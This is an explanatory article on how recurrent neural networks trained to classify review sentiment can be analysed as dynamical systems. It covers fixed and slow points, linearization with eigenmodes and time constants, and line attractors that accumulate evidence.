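# How recurrent networks process context in language, analysed as dynamical systems

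## Recurrent networks that read text word by word

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a record of the earlier elements. When the sequence is a text, the network takes in the first word and computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state. For each later word, it computes a new hidden state from that word and the previous hidden state. The network keeps no other record of the text, so an earlier word can affect the outcome only through the hidden state.

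Dynamical systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes when a rule is applied to it repeatedly. A recurrent network is such a rule, so researchers have used the theory's tools to work out how these networks handle language. Much of this work concerns networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. To do this well, a network has to add up praise and complaint over a hundred words or more, and account for how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad".

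### The update, the input and the readout

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state after word number $t$, and $x_t$ for the vector that encodes that word. One function $F$ turns the old state and the new word into the new state:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$F$ contains the network's weights, which are set by training and then stay the same for every word of every text. So if the network treats two occurrences of a word differently, the hidden states just before them must have differed.

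Words are usually encoded as one-hot vectors, which have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 90,000 words. One-hot vectors hold no information about meaning. "Good" is as far from "great" as it is from "plumber", so any similarity between words has to be learned in the weights. Many networks first apply an embedding, a learned table that replaces each word with a shorter vector. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) uses vectors of 128 numbers. Looking up a word in the table is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by a matrix, so an embedding doesn't change the form of the update.

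After the last word, $T$, the readout turns the hidden state into a prediction. In a task with two labels it is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$\text{logit} = w^\top h_T + b$$

The network predicts a positive review if the logit is positive and a negative review if it is negative. The further the logit is from 0, the more confident the prediction. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that the review is positive, and a logit of 2 to about 88%. With more than two labels, each label has its own readout vector and its own logit. Researchers can also apply the readout after every word to see how the prediction changes as the network reads.

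During training, the network receives whole reviews, each with a single label. The training data doesn't mark "awesome" as praise or "not" as a negation, so the network learns how to process these words from the labels of the reviews in which they occur.

### Four versions of the update

The simplest choice of $F$ is the vanilla RNN:

$$h_t = \tanh(W^{h} h_{t-1} + W^{x} x_t + b)$$

The two matrices mix the old state and the new word, and the function tanh squeezes each result between −1 and 1. The network updates every number in the state this way at each word, which makes it hard to hold a value steady over a long text.

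Gated networks give the state a more direct way to persist. The update-gate RNN (UGRNN) computes a candidate state $c$ by the vanilla formula, and beside it a gate $g$, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1:

$$c = \tanh(W^{ch} h_{t-1} + W^{cx} x_t + b^{c})$$

$$g = \sigma(W^{gh} h_{t-1} + W^{gx} x_t + b^{g})$$

$$h_t = g \odot h_{t-1} + (1-g) \odot c$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A unit keeps most of its old value where $g$ is close to 1, and the candidate replaces most of it where $g$ is close to 0. For example, if a unit's candidate stays at 0 and $g = 0.5$, the unit's value falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten words. With $g = 0.99$, more than a third remains after a hundred words.

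The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a second gate, which multiplies the old state before it enters the candidate. This lets the network compute new content while ignoring selected parts of what it has stored. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design from 1997, keeps two vectors, a memory and an output. One gate scales down the old memory, another scales the new content added to it, and a third controls how much of the memory passes into the output. For analysis, the two vectors together form the hidden state. In the networks that Aitken and colleagues used for natural text, the UGRNNs and GRUs had states of 256 numbers and the LSTMs had states of 512.

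### Reviews, labels and a model without word order

The standard test is binary sentiment classification, in which the network reads a text and labels it positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained all four architectures on three collections of English text. Yelp contained 500,000 user reviews averaging about 175 words, IMDB contained 50,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank contained 11,855 single sentences from film reviews.

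The natural comparison is a bag-of-words model. It assigns one weight to each word in the vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in the review, and adds a constant:

$$\text{logit} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta[t] + b$$

where $\beta[t]$ is the weight of the word in position $t$. Shuffling the review leaves the total unchanged, so this model is blind to word order. It also gives researchers a convenient measure of valence, meaning how positive or negative a word is as evidence: a large positive weight marks a word like "amazing", a large negative weight a word like "awful".

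A classifier that adds up one fixed weight per word cannot handle negation. Suppose "good" has weight +1 and "bad" has weight −1, and the correct totals are −1 for "not good" and +1 for "not bad". Then "not" would need a weight of −2 in the first phrase and +2 in the second. One remedy is to give pairs of adjacent words their own weights, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note improves such classifiers significantly.

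The bag-of-words model is still a strong baseline. On Yelp, the gated networks beat it by only a few percentage points. Most reviews contain enough clearly positive or negative words to be classified by counting them, so handling phrases like "not bad" improves the results only slightly.

### "This movie is not awesome"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed three short reviews to a GRU trained on Yelp and recorded the logit after each word. The plain version was "This movie is awesome. I like it." The second used "extremely awesome" and "definitely like", and the third used "not awesome" and "don't like". The GRU classified all three correctly.

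"This", "movie" and "is" carry little sentiment, and the network passes through identical states on the plain and the negated review while reading them. The states diverge when it reads "not" in the negated review. When the network reads "awesome", the input vector and the weights are the same for both reviews, and only $h_{t-1}$ differs. The change from praise to complaint must therefore come from the state that "not" left behind and the way $F$ combines that state with the next word.

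Context here means that the effect of one word depends on the words around it. Comparing two continuations of the same text measures this effect. In one, the network reads some opening words and then "awesome"; in the other, it reads the same opening and then a blank input, a vector of zeros. The difference between the two resulting logits is the effect of "awesome" after that opening. If the effect is the same after every opening, the network is only accumulating evidence, but if a "not" in the opening changes it, the network is processing context.

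Accumulation also makes the final state depend on many words, but it differs from context, in which one word changes the effect of another. A review with "delicious" near the start and "rude" near the end leaves a state that reflects both, though neither word changes the other's contribution. With a linear update, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, "awesome" would contribute $B x_t$ when it arrives, whatever came before. The network could keep a running total and let old words fade, but "not" could never change the effect of "awesome". Context therefore requires a nonlinear update, which the tanh and the gates supply. In the UGRNN, for example, the old state helps to set the gate, which then multiplies the candidate that contains the new word.

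The networks discussed so far read in one direction only, so a word can affect how they process later words but not earlier ones. Some English modifiers act on what comes before them, such as the suffix "-less" in "soulless". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo predict that a network that reads in both directions would handle these modifiers when reading in reverse.

### Why single units explain little

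Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM, meaning each number in its hidden state, as the network read the first 150 words of a positive and a negative review. The curves had no evident relation to the label. Some units in language networks do track something recognisable, but the same paper cites evidence that these units matter no more to performance than the others.

Single units can be hard to interpret because the readout is a weighted sum over all units, so training need not give any quantity its own unit. Suppose a network with two units has to store a sentiment score $s$ and some other quantity $n$. It might hold $s + n$ in one unit and $s - n$ in the other. Each unit's curve then mixes the two quantities, but the units add up to $2s$, so the sentiment can still be recovered exactly. It is stored along the diagonal between the two units' axes. Real networks have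 hundreds of units and can mix quantities in many more ways.

The alternative is to treat the whole hidden state as one point in the state space, which contains all possible hidden states and has one dimension per unit. As the network reads a text, the point moves one step per word and traces a trajectory. Researchers then look for the directions in which the trajectories vary, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation as possible and each later axis captures as much as possible of what remains.

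In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) define the state of a dynamical system as the information that, together with the present input, determines what happens next, regardless of earlier history. The hidden state of a recurrent network meets this definition exactly. If two different texts bring the network to the same point in state space, it will respond identically to the same subsequent words.

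An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move toward and then stay in, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom and stays there. It may be a single point, a cycle, or a line or surface of points where the state stops changing. Lines and surfaces are useful for memory because the network can store a value as the position where its state settles.

Unlike the marble, which is left alone, a network reading text is pushed by each word, and "awesome" and "terrible" send the same state to different places. Mathematicians call a system autonomous when it runs with no outside influence, and driven when inputs keep arriving. Attractors in the ordinary sense belong to autonomous systems, so Aitken and colleagues study the network with its input set to zero at every step, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, 0)$. The resting places of this system show where the state would settle without input, but experiments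 have to test whether they explain the network's behaviour on real text. The explanation would be weaker if the state moved far from every resting place, or if words arrived faster than the state could settle.

### From Elman's networks to the sentiment classifiers

The study of language networks as dynamical systems goes back to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. Models of the time often received a whole sequence at once, through a row of input slots. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) objected that the slots limit the length of the sequence and that a pattern shifted by one position looks like a different pattern. His simple recurrent network copied the activations of its hidden units into a set of "context units" after each word and fed them back in with the next word.

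In Elman's main language experiment, a network with 150 hidden units read 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words and had to predict each next word. The vocabulary had 29 words, each encoded as a one-hot vector. Elman averaged the hidden states that followed each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs separated from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals, though nothing in the input marked these classes. He then replaced "man" throughout with "zog", a word absent from the training data, and ran the network without further training. The averaged state for "zog" fell where the one for "man" had been in the grouping. Because the network had learned nothing about "zog", the preceding words must have determined this position. Elman acknowledged in a footnote that this influence of context weakens the grouping result, because words of one class follow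 similar words and their averaged states could therefore resemble each other even in an untrained network.

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) next studied a network's trajectories as it processed sentences with relative clauses. He called the network a simple dynamical system and applied PCA to its 70 hidden units. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", which differ in the number of the main subject but share the relative clause. The two trajectories stayed apart along the second principal component throughout the clause and came together after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. Deeper nesting shifted the trajectory to a neighbouring region of the space, and this coding degraded after about three levels. Such plots show where the information is held, but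 not what in the update keeps the two trajectories apart for exactly as long as the grammar requires.

Others approached that question through finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of states according to the symbols they receive. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland showed that Elman's architecture can learn to recognise the strings of a finite-state grammar perfectly. Casey (1996) connected the extraction of such machines from trained networks to the theory of discrete-time dynamics. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak searched numerically for resting points in large trained networks, a method that the sentiment studies adopted.

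The sentiment classifiers are small, and their designs are old. Today's leading language models are transformers, which have no single fixed-size state. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes the state of a transformer generating text as the entire context, which grows with every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers study the classifiers because they can analyse them completely. They can record every number in the state, compute exactly how each depends on the others, delete one direction from the state space and run the test set again. Farid points out that transformers can be inspected in the same way. However, a network with a few hundred units and a single yes-or-no task is much easier to analyse completely. Even so, in the first attempt, in 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues could explain how their networks counted positive and negative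 words, but could only speculate about how the networks processed "not bad".

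## Fixed points, slow points and linear approximation

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the counting mechanism with a search method that Sussillo and Barak had developed on small artificial tasks. The method looks for states that the update $F$ leaves unchanged and replaces $F$ with a linear rule around each of them. $F$ is too complicated to understand everywhere at once, but near these states it acts almost like multiplication by a matrix, and linear algebra describes such systems completely.

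### Searching for states that stay put

A hidden state $h^*$ is a fixed point under zero input if $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$. One could look for fixed points by giving the network no more words and waiting for the state to settle. This only finds stable ones, because the state moves away from all the others. Sussillo and Barak instead measure how far a single update moves a state, and adjust the state until that distance is as small as possible. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

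$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. At a fixed point $q$ is 0, and everywhere else it is positive. It doesn't matter to $q$ whether neighbouring states approach the fixed point or leave it, so the search can find both kinds. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on test texts, record the hidden states it visits, and draw a random sample of them.
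2. Starting from each sampled state, minimise $q$ by following its gradient. The weights stay as they are and only $h$ changes.
3. Keep the end points at which $q$ is below a threshold, which was $10^{-8}$ in the 2019 sentiment study.
4. At each of these points, compute two matrices of derivatives, the recurrent Jacobian $J_{rec}$ and the input Jacobian $J_{inp}$.
5. Break $J_{rec}$ down into its eigenmodes.

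The choice of starting states matters because $q$ has many minima, and a search usually ends in one near where it started. Starting from states the network has visited keeps the search in the part of the state space that the network uses on real text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from 10,000 such states, and Aitken and colleagues added random noise to theirs to cover nearby states too. The 2019 search produced about 500 points for each architecture. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that automates the search, and both sentiment studies cite it.

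### Slow points

A numerical search never brings $q$ to exactly 0, so some threshold is unavoidable. There is also a better reason to accept points that are only approximately fixed. Take a network with a single unit and the update

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^2 + a$$

With $a = 0$, the state 0 is a fixed point. With $a = 0.0001$ there is no fixed point, because every update raises $h$ by at least 0.0001. Yet the state takes about 300 steps to climb from −0.5 to 0.5, and it spends most of them close to 0. A state that starts at 0 moves by less than 0.02 in its first 100 steps. Sussillo and Barak call such a point the ghost of a fixed point. At 0 the value of $q$ is $10^{-8}$, which is the threshold used in the sentiment study.

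They argue that slow points deserve the same attention as fixed points, since few tasks require a network to retain information indefinitely. Accordingly, Aitken and colleagues call a state fixed if it stays approximately constant over the average length of a text in the task.

In one experiment, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units that came to rely on slow points. It received pulses of varying size at random times and had to output the average of the last two, which required storing two numbers. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points and only two true fixed points, although a plane of fixed points, with one direction for each number, could also have stored them. When they placed the network's state on the sheet and left it alone for 1,000 seconds of simulated time, it drifted slowly along the sheet. An ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift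 to matter.

### The linear system near a fixed point

Suppose the state just before word $t$ is a small displacement away from a fixed point, so that $h_{t-1} = h^* + \Delta h_{t-1}$. A first-order Taylor expansion of $F$ around the state $h^*$ and the input 0 gives

$$h_t \approx F(h^*, 0) + J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

The entry of $J_{rec}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of unit $i$'s new value with respect to unit $j$'s old value. In $J_{inp}$, it is the derivative with respect to entry $j$ of the input. Since $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$, subtracting $h^*$ from both sides leaves

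$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

At a slow point, the linear approximation includes a small remainder, $F(h^*, 0) - h^*$, at every step. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo accept a slow point only if this remainder is much smaller than $J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1}$. The displacement $\Delta h_{t-1}$ must therefore be large enough to outweigh the remainder, but small enough that the curvature of $F$ is negligible.

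For the vanilla RNN both matrices can be written down directly. The derivative of $\tanh(z)$ is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, and at a fixed point the tanh of each unit's summed input equals the unit's own value $h_i^*$. Hence

$$(J_{rec})_{ij} = (1 - h_i^{*2})\,W^h_{ij} \qquad (J_{inp})_{ij} = (1 - h_i^{*2})\,W^x_{ij}$$

A unit whose value is near 0 passes changes on at full strength, while a unit near 1 or −1 barely responds. The Jacobian therefore differs between fixed points, even though the weights are the same.

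With one-hot inputs, $J_{inp}\,x_t$ is the word's column of $J_{inp}$ and gives the word's immediate effect on the state. Each later step multiplies that effect by $J_{rec}$, so after $k$ more words it is $J_{rec}^{\,k}\,J_{inp}\,x_t$. If the network starts at $h^*$, its final displacement is the sum of these terms over all the words. A linear update can therefore describe counting, but not phrases like "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another.

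### What a mode takes in, where it stores it and for how long

Multiplying by a matrix $k$ times is easy to follow along its eigenvectors. If $J_{rec}\,r = \lambda r$, a displacement in the pattern $r$ keeps its shape, and each step multiplies its size by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. A matrix with $N$ independent eigenvectors factors as $J_{rec} = R \Lambda L$. The columns of $R$ are the right eigenvectors $r_a$, the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_a$, and the rows of $L = R^{-1}$ are the left eigenvectors $\ell_a^\top$. The effect of a word $k$ steps later is then

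$$J_{rec}^{\,k}\,J_{inp}\,x = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^{k}\; r_a\,(\ell_a^\top J_{inp}\,x)$$

The term in brackets is a single number that Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the input projection. It measures how much of the word's push enters mode $a$, which depends on the left eigenvector. The mode stores this input as a pattern across the units, given by the right eigenvector $r_a$, and a fraction $\lambda_a^k$ of it remains after $k$ more words. The stored pattern affects the prediction only if it overlaps with the readout, because the mode's contribution to the logit contains the factor $w^\top r_a$.

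An eigenvalue becomes easier to interpret as a number of words. After $t$ words a mode has shrunk to $\lambda^t$ of its starting size. Writing the same decay as an exponential, $\lambda^t = e^{-t/\tau}$, and taking logarithms gives $\ln\lambda = -1/\tau$. In general form,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lvert \ln \lvert\lambda\rvert \rvert}$$

The inner absolute value bars are needed because eigenvalues can be negative or complex. Negative eigenvalues flip the pattern's sign at each step, while complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the pattern rotate as it decays. The outer bars keep $\tau$ positive when $|\lambda|$ is above 1 and the mode grows.

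| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant τ, in tokens | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 175 tokens (an average Yelp review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | almost nothing |
| 0.68 | 2.6 | 2% | almost nothing |

The first two eigenvalues differ by less than 1%, but one time constant is ten times the other. A small error in $\lambda$ can therefore greatly change the estimated length of a very long memory.

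### A two-dimensional example

The left and right eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix point the same way. Training doesn't require $J_{rec}$ to be symmetric, and in general they differ. Take

$$J_{rec} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

One of its modes never decays, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\ell_1 = (1, 1)$. The other halves at every step, with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, $r_2 = (1, -1)$ and $\ell_2 = (0, -1)$. We can compare three words that push the state in different directions.

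| Immediate push $J_{inp}\,x$ | $\ell_1^\top J_{inp}\,x$ | One step later | Two steps later | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) |

The network eventually stores the push (0, 1) in full, even though this push is at right angles to the storage direction $r_1$. The push (1, −1) starts with the same first coordinate as (1, 0), but the network ends up storing none of it. If the readout is $w = (1, 0)$, the second word has no effect on the logit at first and its full effect later, while the third word's effect fades away. Predicting what the network will retain about a word requires comparing the word's push with $\ell_1$. Comparing it with $r_1$ or the readout gives the wrong answer for two of these three words.

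### Stable, marginal, unstable and saddle points

The eigenvalues also determine the type of fixed point. If all have a magnitude below 1, every small displacement dies out and the point is stable. If all have a magnitude above 1, every small displacement grows and the point is fully unstable. A saddle has some of each, so the state approaches it along some directions and leaves along others. The number of directions it leaves along is the saddle's index. A marginally stable point has one or more eigenvalues at 1 or very close to it, and the rest below. The sentiment networks approximate a line of fixed points. A small shift along such a line leads to another fixed point, so the eigenvalue in that direction is 1.

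Sussillo and Barak found that saddles had a clear use in a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. An input pulse could set each bit to +1 or −1, giving eight possible memories. A search from 600 visited states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network uses these saddles, the researchers varied the strength of the pulse that causes one of the transitions between memories. As the pulse grew stronger, the state came closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to switch the network to the new memory.

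Saddles also occur in networks trained on language. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They found three stable points, three saddles of index 1 and one saddle of higher index in a GRU with 16 units.

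Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues justify linearization by the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue have a magnitude of exactly 1, so it doesn't cover the marginal modes that a network needs for long memory. For example, the updates $h - h^3$ and $h + h^3$ both have a fixed point at 0 with eigenvalue 1, but the first slowly brings the state back to 0 and the second slowly moves it away. An eigenvalue near 1 is a sign of long memory, but one has to run the network itself to see whether the state stays where it is.

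### How far the approximation reaches

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linear approximation on an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. At each word, they computed the next state with both the full update and the linear approximation around the nearest fixed point. The two results differed by around 10% of the length of the new state vector. A single word often moves the state by only a fraction of its length, so this error can be a large share of the change the word causes.

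Over many words, the errors built up and the two trajectories separated. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. Yet a linear model the researchers trained directly on the task was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM. They conclude that a linear system can do most of the task, and that the linearized network fails because its errors accumulate.

Switching between many linear systems improves the approximation. Sussillo and Barak did this for their moving-average network, using at each moment the linear rule of the closest of 2,000 slow points. This reproduced how the network stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067. The error was about eleven times larger, at 0.074, for how the network moved the previous pulse into its second memory slot. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe choosing which fixed point to expand around as a significant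 challenge of the method.

These results limit the linear system to explaining what a single word does near a given state and which kinds of displacement last. It can't substitute for the network over a whole review.

### Linearizing in the input alone

A word like "not" may push the state to a place where it doesn't rest, and the linear system above needs a point of rest. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo handle this with a second, more modest approximation. They take the state just after the modifier, $h^{mod}$, keep it exactly as it is, and expand only in the next word:

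$$F(h^{mod}, x) \approx F(h^{mod}, 0) + J_{inp}\big|_{(h^{mod},\,0)}\;x$$

The first term on the right is the state the network would move to if the next input were blank. The second is the extra effect of the word $x$. Because the formula isn't expanded in $h$, it applies however fast the state is moving. However, it covers only one step and gives no eigenmodes or time constants.

The UGRNN shows why this step away from fixed points is needed. The input reaches its new state by two routes, through the candidate $c$ and through the gate $g$, and differentiating the update gives

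$$(J_{inp})_{ij} = (1-g_i)(1-c_i^2)\,W^{cx}_{ij} + (h_i - c_i)\,g_i(1-g_i)\,W^{gx}_{ij}$$

At an exact fixed point, $h = c$, because otherwise the update would move the state toward $c$. The second term is then 0, because it makes no difference how the gate mixes the old value and the candidate when they are equal. Away from the fixed point they differ, so the next word can also act through the gate. An analysis confined to fixed points would miss this effect.

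Maheswaranathan and Sussillo checked the linear approximation on a GRU they had trained on a toy language with a few positive and negative words, one negator and one intensifier. On average, the linear estimate of a word's effect on the readout was 91.8% of the effect under the full update. This figure is a mean of ratios, so overestimates for some words could offset underestimates for others.

### Zero input and real text

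All of these are fixed points of a network with zero input, but a network reading text receives a word at every step. The choice of input can change which fixed points exist. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. Each input value had its own fixed point, which did not exist without that input, so a search at zero input would have missed the points that explained the oscillations.

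Maheswaranathan and colleagues answer the objection for their sentiment networks in a footnote. They repeated the linearization around the average embedding of all words instead of zero, and the results did not change. The average embedding was almost zero, with a norm below $8 \times 10^{-3}$. Zero is therefore a fair substitute for the average word, but this doesn't show that the individual words in a text are close enough to the average for the linear approximation to hold.

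Another of their experiments addresses the objection more directly. They set the network to states it had visited on test reviews and let it run without input. Its speed, measured relative to the length of the state, approached 0 within a few steps in every case and was often low from the start. So on real reviews the state is usually near a fixed or slow point of the zero-input system. This probably depends on the task. Most words in a review carry little information about its sentiment, so the state has time to settle between the ones that do. A network that must predict every next word is probably less likely to stay near such points, and would need to be tested separately.

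### Missed points and hand-set thresholds

A search from sampled states can miss fixed points without any indication that it has done so. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) studies networks with piecewise-linear updates, for which an exact method can list every fixed point. One such network had 17. An approximate search with the same computing budget, measured in matrix inversions, generally failed to find them all. That search works differently from minimising $q$, so its failure rate doesn't carry over, but minimising $q$ isn't guaranteed to find every fixed point either.

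The number of starting points also varies widely. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used over 25,000. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports six for each of the two rhythms it studied, all close to the average activity during that rhythm. Six may be enough to find one fixed point in a known region, but not to support a claim about how many fixed points a network has. Missing one point on a densely sampled line matters little because its neighbours still show the line, but missing a saddle can hide how the network gets from one state to another.

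Researchers also set the threshold by hand. *JEDI* (2026) uses $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$, a million times looser, for a model of recordings from the motor cortex. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) accepts anything below $7 \times 10^{-3}$ and merges candidates within a distance of 1 of each other. The formulas for $q$ also differ. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues use the same $10^{-8}$ threshold as the sentiment study, but they halve the squared distance, while that study divides it by $N$. For a network of 16 units, this makes their test eight times stricter.

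A threshold is easier to interpret when converted into movement per word. Under the sentiment study's formula, $q = 10^{-8}$ means that a typical unit changes by 0.0001 per word. If it kept moving at that speed in the same direction, it would move less than 0.02 over 175 words, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is close enough to fixed for reviews of ordinary length, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds. Over 10,000 words, the same drift could add up to 1, and the point would no longer count as a memory.

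A perfect line or plane of fixed points needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point, and almost any small change to the weights destroys it. Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights of their moving-average network. The output began to drift and $q$ rose at all the slow points, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the network's mean squared error remained below 0.01 on average. The exact fixed points of a trained network may therefore be less informative than the slow region around them, which can survive noise in the weights and still hold a value for as long as the task requires.

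## How evidence accumulates along lines, planes and simplexes

A network that classifies a long review has to keep a running total, adding the evidence in each word and holding the result while it reads words that carry none. To do this, it needs a separate fixed point for every possible total. A single stable fixed point can't store a total because the state returns to the same place after every input. Two stable points can record whether the evidence so far is more positive or negative, but not by how much.

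A line attractor is a one-dimensional curve of fixed points that attracts nearby states. A state pushed off the curve returns to it, but a state moved along the curve stays at its new position. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), a continuous attractor, such as a line, ring or plane, can store as many continuous values as it has dimensions.

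Neuroscientists modelled brain circuits as line attractors long before anyone applied the idea to text. The eye muscles need a steady signal to hold the gaze, but the brain's commands for rapid eye movements arrive as brief pulses. According to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), the circuit that turns these pulses into a steady signal was one of the first that researchers modelled as a line attractor. A single neuron in this circuit doesn't keep firing after a brief stimulus, so the steady signal depends on the connections between neurons. When experimenters weakened those connections with drugs, the circuit lost its signal sooner.

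### How a line attractor adds up words

The linear approximation around a fixed point shows how the addition works. Let mode 1 be the slowest mode, and let $s_t = \ell_1^\top \Delta h_t$ be the state's position along it after word $t$. Multiplying the linear update by $\ell_1^\top$ gives

$$s_t = \lambda_1 s_{t-1} + \ell_1^\top J_{inp}\,x_t$$

If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the network starts at $s_0 = 0$, the position after the last word is the sum of all the input projections. The readout turns this position into a contribution to the logit:

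$$w^\top r_1\, s_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (w^\top r_1)(\ell_1^\top J_{inp}\,x_t)$$

Each word contributes a fixed number regardless of its neighbours, so this is a bag-of-words model. A word's weight $\beta$ is how strongly it pushes the state along the line, multiplied by how strongly the readout responds to that movement. If "great" contributes +1 and "awful" contributes −1.5, a review with two uses of "great" and one of "awful" ends at +0.5.

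A word may also push the state off the line. The eigenvalues in those directions are well below 1, so this part of the push disappears within a few words. Real networks deviate from the formula in two ways. When $\lambda_1$ is slightly below 1, a word's contribution shrinks by that factor with each later word. The Jacobians also change along the line, so a word's weight can depend on how positive or negative the review has been so far.

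### Testing the hypothesis on review classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an LSTM on Yelp reviews. Over 1,000 test reviews, the first two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. An untrained LSTM's states spread over many more dimensions on the same reviews, so training caused the compression. When plotted on the principal components, trajectories started near the centre and moved in small steps toward one end for positive reviews and toward the other for negative ones. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" caused most of the movement.

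A line attractor would explain this, but so might other mechanisms, such as a slow drift that depends on the review. The researchers therefore derived four predictions from the line attractor hypothesis and checked each one.

The fixed points should form a curve that runs in the direction of the readout weights. The roughly 500 points from the search did so in a plot of the first two principal components. Two further results suggest that they also lie near a curve in the full state space, rather than in a wide cloud that only looks like a curve when flattened. First, the plot's axes captured nearly all the variation among the fixed points, even though the researchers had fitted the axes to the states the network visited. Second, the researchers applied locally linear embedding, which looks for a low-dimensional surface in the full state space by comparing each point with its neighbours. It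 assigned each fixed point a coordinate between −1 and 1 that matched its position along the plotted curve.

Every fixed point should also attract nearby states and be marginally stable. The network did settle within a few steps when its input stopped. Nearly all modes decayed, and the network retained information only in the few with eigenvalues close to 1. The slowest lasted about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the others less. Only the slowest mode could therefore carry most of the evidence through an average Yelp review of about 175 words.

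The third prediction was that positive and negative words would have clearly separable effects on the state. To test this, the researchers sorted words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier and computed each word's immediate effect on the state, $J_{inp}\,x$. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects. The weights came from a separate model, so the method of sorting did not guarantee this result.

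Finally, the network should store these pushes along the line of fixed points. The researchers averaged the slowest mode's input projection separately over 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, the averages for positive and negative words had opposite signs, and the average for neutral words stayed near 0. The mode's right eigenvector, the direction in which it stores a push, pointed along the line. The researchers compared it with random vectors of the same dimension. Those are almost perpendicular to any given direction, so chance can't explain the eigenvector's alignment with the line.

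The researchers repeated the analysis for all twelve combinations of the four architectures and three datasets, and report the same mechanism in nearly all of them. The agreement between the vanilla RNN and the LSTM is striking because their update rules differ so much. For each combination, however, the researchers analysed only the networks that performed best on validation data, so the results don't show how often training leads to a line attractor.

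### What the line leaves unexplained

Unlike the other eleven networks, the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation, which was visible in the distribution of its hidden states. The researchers describe it as another solution to the task but don't analyse it further. A network can evidently learn to classify reviews without its hidden state settling between words.

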